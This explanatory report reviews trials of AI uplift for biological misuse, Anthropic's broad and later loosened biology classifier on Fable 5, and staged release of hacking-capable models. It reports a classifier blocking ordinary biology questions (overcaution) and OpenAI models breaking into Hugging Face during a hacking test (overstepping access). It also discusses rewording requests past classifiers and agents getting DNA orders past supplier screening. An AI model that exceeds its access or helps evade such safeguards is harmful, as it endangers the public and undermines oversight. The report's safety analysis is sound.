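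Models also do well on longer digital tasks. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on writing code for laboratory robots, designing DNA fragments, and getting DNA orders past suppliers' safety screening. Every agent beat the median expert on all three tasks. The agents did better when they could use published methods than when the task needed new reasoning.

The specialists' low scores partly reflect the rules of the written tests. An answer gets credit only if it includes every correct statement and no false ones, and the specialists had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Experts also wrote the questions in technical language, so a high score doesn't show whether a novice would know what to ask. Now that models pass most of these tests, researchers have to study people using the models.

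### The trials with people

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of novices working at a computer. Anthropic has mostly tested people with doctorates, and Reflection AI tested people with no scientific education.

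| Trial | Who took part | Comparison | Task | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial, mid-2025 models | 153 people with little laboratory experience | Internet without AI | Eight weeks of hands-on work | Classifiers off |
| Computer-based study, mid-2025 models | 57 biology novices | Internet without AI | Eight sets of questions and design problems, up to 13 hours for the longest | On |
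| Claude Mythos Preview, protocol | PhD-level biologists, 12 with the model and 6 without | Internet without AI; older Claude models | Written laboratory procedure for a known virus, 16 hours | Removed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, scenario | 10 PhD-level biologists | None reported | Plan for a catastrophic biological agent, up to 16 hours | Removed |
| Claude Mythos 5, scenario | Five teams of a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user | None reported | Plan for a catastrophic biological attack | Removed |
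| Beam | 20 people without scientific education | Kimi K3, another open-weight model | Written plan for recreating a known pandemic virus, five hours | Not reported |

### No significant gain in the laboratory

Most of Active Site's participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with AI models and 76 to a group with only the internet. Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and participants chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Together, these tasks served as a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

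In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. One more success in the group with models would have nearly closed the gap.

The more detailed results slightly favour the models. Of the participants with a model, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without one. The difference fell just short of statistical significance overall, but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The model group also finished this task about six days sooner, and had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked across the tasks.

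Because few people finished the whole sequence, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that someone with AI was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

If 10% of novices succeed at a task with the internet alone, the interval implies that between 7.4% and 26.2% would succeed with AI, with a central estimate of 14.2%. AI might have made no difference, slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chances. The estimated probability of at least some benefit is 85.5%, so it would be wrong to cite the trial as proof that models don't help. The trial does make a fivefold or tenfold gain on a typical task look very unlikely, at least for similar people using similar models.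 The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, which makes it less trustworthy, but other versions of the statistical model gave similar pooled results.

The trial's preplanned comparison is even less informative. The expected rates of completing the sequence were 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the model group. At the actual success rates, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds.

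An interval also leaves out uncertainty about how well the experiment represents a real attack. Active Site made success easier than it would be for someone working alone by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the work and letting people attempt stages separately. But participants couldn't study between sessions and had only eight weeks, whereas a determined attacker could take longer.

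### A large gain at the computer

Zhang and colleagues found much more uplift. Access to models multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Ten of the 57 novices had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and some programming experience, and each worked either with AI or without it, usually on a single long task.

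Novices' average accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times. The headline "four times as accurate" is slightly too high because it treats a change in odds as a change in accuracy. On a virology test, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, while experts using only the internet scored 22%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison.

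Models working alone often scored even higher than the participants who used them. This suggests that many participants mostly passed on the model's answers, and did worse when they overruled it. To that extent, the participants' scores were another measure of the model's knowledge. The result is still relevant to misuse, because an attacker can benefit from a correct answer without understanding it.

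The benefit of using models disappeared on one long virology task, where the group without models scored 0.58 and the group with them scored 0.53. Everyone had received the key scientific paper in advance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the advantage, which would mean that models help partly by finding the right literature. However, an accidental omission from the participants' instructions makes the result hard to interpret.

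The models in this study had their ordinary safeguards on, but 89.6% of participants with access gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. This is a problem for developers who rely on such safeguards, though it is weak evidence about stricter ones. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections, and many of the questions concerned ordinary dual-use science that a developer might not have wanted to block.

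### Knowing and doing

Both studies used models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so newer models can't explain why only one found a large effect. The likelier explanation is that doing laboratory work differs from answering questions about it. Biologists rely on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

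Active Site's records show that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. The group with models ordered its first materials sooner, but was no more likely to order the right ones. A specialist might have caught these mistakes, but novices often lack the background to notice an error or ask a useful follow-up question. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it.

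Poor use of the models may explain part of the gap. Some participants barely used them, and 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. But the participants who used the models most were no more successful at growing cells than the others, so more use alone wouldn't have closed the gap.

Tacit knowledge was also less of an obstacle to growing cells than experts had assumed. They expected this to be hard to learn without a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. The main barriers were assembling DNA and producing the virus. If the models failed at DNA assembly mainly because they handled DNA sequences badly, better models could remove that barrier without users gaining manual skill. By November 2026, 11 of the 13 open-weight models that Reflection AI tested could solve each of ten DNA fragment design problems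 at least once in three attempts. Nobody built those designs in a laboratory, so the results are better grounds for repeating the trial than for predicting its outcome.

### Trials on 2026 models

Earlier planning exercises showed no measurable benefit from AI models, but more recent ones have shown some. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares human trials since 2023. It lists two trials from 2024, one with 15 teams and one with 30 experts, that found no significant effect, and it reports an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Such ratios often come from trials with only eight to ten participants, and an eight-person laboratory trial by Anthropic in 2025 found no evidence of uplift.

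In April 2026 Anthropic reported two trials of Mythos Preview. In one, PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons wrote a full laboratory procedure for recovering a known virus. The group with the model earned 64% of the available points on average, against 37% for the group with only the internet. But procedures written with the model contained an average of 4.3 of the 18 errors that graders had listed as each enough to make the procedure fail, and even the best had two. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average below 1.8 would be a notable result.

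The model clearly improved the written procedures, but not enough for any of them to work. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the control group had only six people. The comparison with older Claude models is also shaky, because participants spread their 16 hours of work over three days in some trials and four in others. In five further attempts, the model worked without a biologist and averaged 4.0 critical errors, about as many as the biologists who used it.

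In the other trial, ten PhD-level biologists planned a catastrophic biological agent. Outside graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and substantially helped by the model. The trial had no control group, so it can't show how much the model helped, but it does show that the model failed to tell workable approaches from unworkable ones. In a separate exercise, specialists consistently produced largely feasible scenarios, and most rated the model as a time-saver rather than a substitute for an expert.

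Anthropic repeated the planning exercise in 2026 with a stronger model, Mythos 5, and five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user. Every plan again had critical gaps. The results were more worrying in a harmless exercise, in which six pairs, each made up of a biologist and an AI expert, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary crop disease. The biologist was a plant-disease specialist in three pairs and a general microbiologist in the other three. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs, which suggests that the model compensated for the generalists' lack of specialist knowledge.

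The advantage shrank when Anthropic ran a similar exercise on Mythos 5.1. The specialists did slightly better, although graders couldn't reliably tell which group had produced which work. Each exercise had five or six pairs, so one unusually good biologist could change the result. Neither exercise had a group without the model, so they compare generalists with specialists and don't measure uplift over existing tools.

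In the Beam trial, Reflection AI asked twenty novices to each write a plan, giving ten of them its own model, Beam, and the other ten Kimi K3. Both models date from the second half of 2026. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, which goes beyond the evidence because the trial had no internet-only group. The person who scored 56 also matters more than a typical result would, because catastrophic misuse needs only one capable attacker. A model that greatly helps one person in ten could be dangerous even if the median user gains nothing. Groups of ten are too small to show whether this person's score was due to the model, ability or luck.

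### Whether to study novices or trained people

The main reason to study novices is their number. If a model could replace years of training, far more people could attempt an attack. But novices start so far from success that even a large improvement may not be enough. Someone with training may need only a little help, and can make better use of it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, argues that people with a basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can evaluate the answers. Specialists would gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 likewise noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward.

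A small effect on trained people can matter as much as a large one on novices. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 novices want to cause an outbreak, each with a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, and 10 trained biologists have the same aim, each with a 1-in-100 chance. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.01 for the novices and 0.1 for the biologists. A model that makes the novices five times as likely to succeed adds 0.04 expected attacks, while one that makes the biologists one and a half times as likely to succeed adds 0.05. If only one trained biologist had the motive, the model would add only 0.005 expected attacks by helping that biologist, and novices would be the bigger worry. The dispute therefore depends partly on how many trained people would ever attempt an attack, which no uplift trial can measure.

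No published laboratory trial seems to have compared trained biologists with and without a model. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the Active Site trial, explained in an essay for METR that such trials are harder to run because experts are harder to recruit than novices, success is difficult to define when the work is new, and research with dual-use potential needs closer oversight. Anthropic's trials partly fill this gap, but they produce written designs that the company can't test, so it relies on a grader's opinion of whether they would work.

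### The sceptics' case and the reply

Sceptics can argue that restrictions prevent little if people fail even with an unrestricted model. The most realistic experiment produced the least alarming result, even though the safety classifiers were off and participants were given a laboratory. A real novice would also have to obtain equipment and materials without attracting attention. In the planning trials, every plan had serious flaws, even with the safeguards removed and participants who had doctorates.

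Experts have also overestimated the danger. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the Active Site result before it was known, including virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks, about five times the real figure. Virologists did worst, with a median of 40%, and superforecasters did best, with 16%. Part of the error came from overestimating novices in general, since forecasters also expected too much of the internet group, but most forecasters also overestimated how much models would help.

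The usual objection to trial results is that they lag behind the newest models. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. The delay is due more to staff time than to money. The trial took four people more than a year, while its $1.9 million cost was similar to that of developing some biology benchmarks. In the METR essay, Righetti proposes running a new trial about every six months, with quick tests for the models released in between. According to the essay, the result implies a lower risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks, but trials may underestimate what people could do once they learn to use the models well.

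The lag weakens the sceptics' conclusion but doesn't show that the opposite is true. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected only 7% of participants given a model to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They may be underestimating progress, as forecasters of benchmark scores often have. But no published trial has shown that newer models make novices much more capable in the laboratory.

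The same survey gives a rough estimate of how uplift affects the risk of catastrophe. The median forecaster put the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage at 0.3%, and lowered this to 0.2% after learning the results. Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to suppose that 25% of people with models succeeded in a future trial, compared with 5% of those without, and the median forecast was then 0.7%. This is 0.4 percentage points above the initial 0.3%, or 400 more expected deaths a year if each outbreak kills 100,000 people.

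A restriction that prevented a tenth of those deaths could be justified despite considerable drawbacks. But the death estimate depends on a trial result that nobody has obtained and on forecasts that include laboratory accidents. The middle half of the original forecasts also ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference, so people who accept the same trial results can still reach opposite conclusions about a restriction.

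### Which limits the evidence supports

The case is strongest for narrow limits on help with planning and designing a biological weapon. In trials, both novices and trained biologists did better at this work with a model, and few legitimate users need weapon-specific help. The trials show that blocking such help would deny an attacker something useful, but not that it would prevent an attack.

Protections against novices making known weapons rest more on precaution. Anthropic says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 has crossed the relevant threshold, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as if they had. The laboratory evidence is compatible with that caution but doesn't establish the danger. Righetti argues for acting early because good classifiers take months to build and improve with use. A company that waited for a trial to show danger wouldn't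 have them ready when the result came in. That is a strong argument for developing safeguards but a weaker one for applying them broadly. Like Stein-Perlman, Righetti thinks a developer can sometimes wait to tighten its limits, provided it runs the model itself and misuse is unlikely.

Broad limits on advanced research biology, such as those on Fable 5, have the least direct support. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, though it found this much less clear than for earlier models. It still restricted the public version because it thought the model could probably speed up well-funded expert teams and raise their chances of success. No published trial has tested that claim in a laboratory.

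Anthropic's strongest piece of evidence that AI models help people make biological weapons was the crop-disease exercise. Pairs using AI produced plans in 16 hours that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without it. If that estimate is even roughly right, a block broad enough to keep this help from a weapons team would also keep biologists from saving weeks of work on a single project.

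## How biology limits on Claude Fable 5 were set and loosened

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and set it to pass almost every biology question to a weaker model. Two months later it loosened this limit for everyday health and study questions but kept it for professional biologists, who still need Anthropic's approval to use its strongest models in their own field. The limit fit awkwardly with Anthropic's marketing, which promoted the model's value for drug discovery, as pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported.

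Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only vetted users can get. Fable 5's biology limit is in the software around the model, so Anthropic can tighten or loosen it without retraining the model.

### From a narrow block to a broad one

The classifiers Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 blocked only what it called "a narrow class" of information about weapons. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said the worry was that a "novice terrorist" might make a far more destructive weapon with the model's help. A narrow block is suited to stopping a novice, who has to ask for things that few legitimate users need.

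By June 2026 Anthropic was no longer certain that a narrow block was enough. It had become concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with highly risky research, and its models had improved at real scientific work. A team of trained biologists could seek help with a weapon by asking how a mutation changes a protein, which would look like drug research. Concern about expert teams as well as novices therefore gave Anthropic a reason to block ordinary research questions.

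Anthropic's main published example concerned adeno-associated viruses, which carry genes into patients' cells in gene therapy. Models had to predict how a genetic change would affect how the virus's outer shell assembles. The test used unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Anthropic had not trained its models for this task, yet the Mythos-class ones beat specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. But Anthropic acknowledges that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and the models did no laboratory work.

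Anthropic explained its view of the danger more fully in August in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which said its assessments showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor abilities they could not find anywhere else. No published laboratory trial has tested this claim for expert teams. Anthropic also cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. This is evidence that capable attackers exist, but weaker evidence that they would use Fable 5, since they would have to share their secrets with an American company that keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to look for misuse.

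The company's claim that good and bad uses are hard to tell apart is better supported. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier given only a request to isolate a toxin can't distinguish a good use from a bad one.

### Rules, training data and a safety margin

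Anthropic first writes a "constitution" for the classifier, a set of rules about which content to block and which to allow. Staff use these rules to develop training examples, and the classifier learns from the examples to sort requests it has never seen. To change what the classifier blocks, Anthropic rewrites the rules, updates the examples and retrains the classifier.

Anthropic sorts biology requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless but close to dual-use, and clearly harmless. The classifier should block the first two, and Anthropic also blocks the third as a safety margin. At launch, this margin covered almost all of biology.

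A margin makes sense because classifiers make mistakes and attackers disguise their requests. If the boundary ran exactly along the edge of the dual-use group, slightly rewording a dangerous request might get it through. With a wide margin, the attacker has to make the request look much more innocent, and will probably lose some of the detail that made the answer useful.

Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the request falls outside the harmful and dual-use groups. If the classifier blocks a vaccine researcher's virology question, it has worked as intended, even though the researcher means no harm. Anthropic's false-positive figures therefore leave out much of the burden on biologists.

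The fallback model at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete the riskiest requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic later made Opus 5 the fallback for biology. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains that people who choose Opus 5 themselves can ask about biology without triggering a fallback because Anthropic considers that model less dangerous in the field.

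In Anthropic's apps, the rest of the conversation stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the classifier again, because the blocked question is still in the conversation. Developers who use Fable through its API have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request simply stops.

### Mitochondria, prions and "Hello"

Users ran into the launch classifier's limits within a day. Silicon Canals describes tests by The Verge and Business Insider in which Fable 5 passed the question "What are mitochondria" to Opus 4.8. It did the same with questions about mRNA vaccines, basic cancer mechanisms and prions, the misfolded proteins behind some brain diseases.

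A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported blocks in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, when the prompt was only "Hello". The classifiers also check files and memory, so material from a disease-modelling project probably triggered the blocks. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

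Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions. Silicon Canals misquotes the figure as more than 95%. The average covers all users and all restricted subjects, and most people never ask about biology, so it could be that low even if every biologist's session triggered a fallback. If one session in 25 belonged to a biologist, those fallbacks would add only four percentage points to the average.

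The most detailed outside numbers come from *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a short study with no named author or institution. It tested Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions for AI models, each in a separate session. Fable 5 blocked 43, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
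| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The study is anonymous, so it deserves less trust than one whose author has a reputation to lose. But it describes its method in enough detail for someone to repeat it, and its central result agrees with Anthropic's statement that it launched the model with almost all biology blocked. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes, so at least some of the mistaken blocks had nothing to do with dangerous knowledge.

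The study's finer comparisons are weaker. It emphasises that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, but the difference is only four questions. If the classifier treated the two subjects alike, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The overall block rate of 36% also depends on the mix of subjects tested, and would have been lower with more philosophy and higher with more medicine. Anthropic has since replaced the classifier, so no one can now check the result against it.

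### The August revision

Anthropic announced a new classifier on 7 August. Staff had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could now help people with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons, and health workers with more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

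Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September announcement of the next version, applies the 85% figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, whereas the August announcement applied it to biology fallbacks in general. The difference matters to professionals because a large fall in all biology fallbacks could come almost entirely from requests by students and patients, and a biologist who designs proteins might have noticed no change.

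The August figure of an 85% drop in fallbacks suggests that about one biology question in seven still fell back, assuming that nearly all of them did at launch and that people kept asking the same mix of questions. This estimate is rough, but it fits a classifier that still covers most research biology.

Anthropic did not publish the rate at which the revised classifier misses harmful requests. It says only that the classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. Outsiders need the miss rate to judge the change, because a developer can reduce false positives by making the classifier better at telling requests apart, which need not let more dangerous requests through, or by moving the boundary of what it blocks, which usually lets more through. Anthropic says it did both, and without a miss rate outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

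### Why rare attackers mean many false alarms

If malicious requests are rare, even an accurate classifier will block more harmless requests than malicious ones. In an example with invented numbers, one biology request in a million is malicious, and the classifier blocks 99% of malicious requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100 million requests, it blocks 99 of the 100 malicious ones and about a million harmless ones, or roughly 10,000 harmless requests for each malicious one.

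In general, the number of harmless requests blocked for each harmful one stopped is

f × (1 − m) / (t × m)

where m is the malicious share of requests, f the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks, and t the share of malicious requests that it catches. When m is tiny, it dominates the result. Raising t from 99% to 100% barely changes the ratio, while halving f halves it.

In the next table, the malicious share stays at one in a million and the classifier varies. All figures are illustrative, and each row assumes 100 million requests.

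| Classifier | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless blocked per harmful stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks 95% of harmless requests, catches 99% of harmful ones | 95 million | 1 | About 960,000 |
| Blocks 1%, catches 99% | 1 million | 1 | About 10,100 |
| Blocks 0.15%, catches 99% | 150,000 | 1 | About 1,500 |
| Blocks 0.15%, catches 90% | 150,000 | 10 | About 1,700 |

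The first row is closest to Fable 5 at launch, when Anthropic blocked almost everything. The last two rows show why the miss rate matters. Both have 85% fewer false positives than the second, so a company could announce the same improvement for either, but the last classifier lets through ten times as many harmful requests.

Whether 10,000 false alarms are worth one interception depends on how much a false alarm costs and how much damage the interception is likely to prevent. Suppose each false alarm triggers a fallback that wastes five minutes of a biologist's time, worth $5. Then 10,000 false alarms cost about $50,000. Stopping one malicious request is worth that cost if it lowers the chance of a pandemic that would do $1 trillion of damage by more than 1 in 20 million, or the chance of an attack that would do $1 billion of damage by more than 1 in 20,000.

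At the launch classifier's ratio, the cost is nearly a hundred times higher, about $4.8 million for each harmful request stopped. To be worth that cost, blocking a malicious request has to lower the chance of the trillion-dollar pandemic by about 1 in 200,000. Blocking a competent weapons team's request could still reduce the risk that much, but this seems very unlikely for a request from someone idle or incompetent, and most malicious requests probably come from people who would never get far.

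The same calculation applies to loosening a limit. Going from the second row to the fourth spares 850,000 harmless users and lets nine more harmful requests through. At $5 per user, the benefit is $4.25 million, so the change is worthwhile if each of the nine requests carries less than about $470,000 of expected harm. If the classifier has improved and misses no more harmful requests than before, as in the third row, the change is worthwhile however much harm a missed request would do.

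The example leaves out persistence, which favours the attacker. Someone who rewords a request 100 times, with an independent 1% chance of success each time, has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. But a weapons project needs many answers, and repeated blocks give Anthropic a reason to examine the account.

### Who pays

Everyone benefits from preventing a pandemic, but the classifier mainly burdens people who work with biology, such as toxicologists, who see fallbacks all day. People in unrelated fields, such as philosophy, may never see one.

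Some users also pay for blocked requests. Anthropic charges for biology requests that its classifier stops before the model has written anything, and charges separately for the fallback model's answer. It says the purpose is to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that biology is among the categories with the fewest false positives as of September 2026. Charging makes it more expensive to try a hundred rewordings, but a researcher with a legitimate virology question pays the same fee, and Anthropic wouldn't count that block as an error. The company's usage policy does say that a blocked request doesn't in itself indicate a violation.

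The limits also put Anthropic at a commercial disadvantage. Biotechnology companies are valuable customers, and Silicon Canals pointed out that rival models look more attractive to them while Fable refuses their questions.

The company's main defence of the launch is that waiting for a more precise classifier would have been worse, because it would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. The dates support this, since the revised classifier arrived 59 days after the launch, although the model was offline for part of that time after a US government order. Launching with the broad block left biologists roughly where a delay would have, with Opus 4.8, and gave everyone else a better model two months sooner.

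Instead of delaying the launch, Anthropic could also have released Fable 5 with the narrow classifier it already used on other models, which would have given biologists two months of help that they didn't get. Whether that would have been reckless depends on how much the model could help an expert team, not on how much harm a delay would have done. The argument also applies only to the temporary part of the block. It explains why a question about mitochondria fell back in June, but not why one about molecular design still falls back in December.

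Anthropic could also have had verified access ready on launch day. In June it said some biomedical researchers could join a programme "in the coming weeks". On 27 August, eleven weeks after the launch, it reported that it had enrolled the first participants. In the same announcement, it offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted places, but those in biology and chemistry could use only Opus-class models.

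### Verified access for biologists

The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, gives approved professionals a version of Claude with looser biology limits and all other safeguards in place. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, though Anthropic said it was working to extend access to partners abroad. Researchers with grants from the company's rare-disease programme may also be eligible for exemptions if the classifiers interfere with their projects.

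Vetting addresses the base-rate problem directly. A classifier's only evidence of a stranger's purpose is a few lines of text, whereas a reviewer can examine an institution, its laboratory and its safety record. If, in the illustrative case, vetted users had sent nine-tenths of the harmless requests that the classifier blocks, exempting them would cut the false alarms per interception from about 10,000 to about 1,000. The classifier would still catch as many malicious strangers as before.

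The well-resourced attackers who led Anthropic to broaden the block are also the people best able to pass vetting. A state can set up a respectable company or recruit someone inside a real laboratory. Vetting probably works better against lone attackers, whom the older, narrow classifiers already aimed to stop. It also favours large institutions over students, small companies and researchers in countries the programme has yet to reach.

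OpenAI similarly runs a Life Science Research Special Access Program for selected institutions that have service agreements with it. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls before granting access. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

The arrangement has continued through two new versions of the model. Under Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the version now on general sale, many biology questions still go to Opus 5, and life scientists can apply to the verification programme. Applicants whom Anthropic accepts can use the same underlying model with looser biology limits, which *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes.

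How much the others lose depends on the task. On a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap well within the margin of error that Anthropic gave for an earlier round of the same test. Protein design, where the classifier does intervene, better shows what biologists are missing. Outside laboratories tested designs by Mythos 5.1 and found that nearly half bound to their targets, compared with the 10–15% typical in the field.

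On Anthropic's own protein-design benchmark, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%. The cheaper Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%, which is higher than Mythos 5.1's score. If the second-best model is nearly as good at a dangerous task as the best one, sending people to it does little to protect the public, although biologists also lose little. Anthropic avoids this for now by using the older Opus 5 as the fallback for biology. Legitimate biologists who are sent to Opus 5 therefore get a less capable model, and the gap will grow each time Fable improves and the fallback does not.

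## Limited release and verified access for models that can hack

Anthropic's biology limits on Fable have no planned end, but for hacking, developers have tried something closer to a head start for defenders. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each reserved a model, or its strongest hacking functions, for selected defenders, and each had a comparable model with safeguards on general sale within nine weeks.

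### Why hacking differs from biology

Security engineers and criminals both start by looking for vulnerabilities, flaws that let someone make software do what its owner never intended. Criminals then write exploits, programs that take advantage of those flaws. Engineers repair the flaws, but they also write exploits to prove that a flaw matters and to check that a repair works. Blocking a model from writing exploits therefore obstructs routine defence, whereas few doctors or biologists ever need help that is specific to weapons.

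Developers can also fix software flaws quickly by distributing an update, which is not possible for the human body. Anthropic worked with Mozilla to find flaws in version 147 of its Firefox browser, and Mozilla fixed them in version 148. When Anthropic later tested how well Claude Mythos Preview could exploit the old version, nearly every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws, and anyone who had updated the browser was already safe from both.

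The main argument for giving defenders a model first is that they can strengthen their systems before attackers have similar tools. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) makes this argument about Google's partners, describing their early access as a "vital adaptation window."

Each additional week of a head start is worth less than the last, because fewer flaws remain to fix. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model can find 1,000 dangerous flaws, that defenders with exclusive access fix a tenth of the remaining ones each week, and that each flaw still open at release leads to $1 million of damage. The first week of delay then prevents $100 million of damage. If the delay costs everyone else $40 million a week, it is worth continuing until about 400 flaws remain, which takes nine weeks. This argument supports a temporary limit, lasting roughly until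 another week of delay would cost more than the damage it prevents.

In practice the head start helps defenders less than this, because a patch protects only people who install it. Attackers can study a published patch to learn where the flaw was, and models are now very good at exploiting known flaws. New software also brings new flaws, and more capable models find old ones that earlier models missed, so defenders need another head start with each new generation of models.

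Evidence about hacking is more direct than evidence about biology. The laboratory trial of novices suggested that good written instructions don't guarantee successful lab work. A model that hacks does the work itself, at a computer, and testers can let it attack copies of real software. Because the model acts on its own, it can also do damage without a malicious user. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Restrictions on customers would not have prevented that, so developers also have to restrict what models can reach when testing them.

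### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a large increase in hacking ability. The model solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used from Cybench, a set of hacking-competition puzzles, in all ten attempts at each, and Anthropic concluded that the test had become too easy to be informative. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real open-source software from general descriptions. Mythos Preview scored 83% on it, compared with 67% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6.

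The Firefox test is more informative about attacks. Opus 4.6 had earlier produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes that Opus had found and let it try each group five times. Mythos Preview reliably picked out the most useful flaws and built exploits from them. It could use four flaws to run its own code, while Opus could use only one, unreliably. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer, so a success was only part of a real attack.

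Anthropic also found that the model could discover and exploit zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and browsers. This mattered more to the decision than the benchmark scores because no patch exists for a zero-day.

Outside testers, whom the card doesn't name, tried an early version of Mythos Preview on cyber ranges, practice networks with weaknesses common in real organisations. It was the first model to complete one from start to finish. It carried out a simulated attack on a corporate network that the testers estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. They concluded that, without human help, it could attack at least small business networks with weak security.

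The ranges had weak security and no active defences, while many real networks have tools that would detect or slow an intruder. The model failed on another range that simulated industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. However, its results were still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could produce, so a better-funded attempt might have gone further. The tests are good evidence of danger to neglected networks, but much weaker evidence about well-defended power stations or banks.

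Anthropic withheld the model from broad release because wide access could speed up attacks as well as repairs. Instead, it gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing that allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026), the company announced no plan to sell it.

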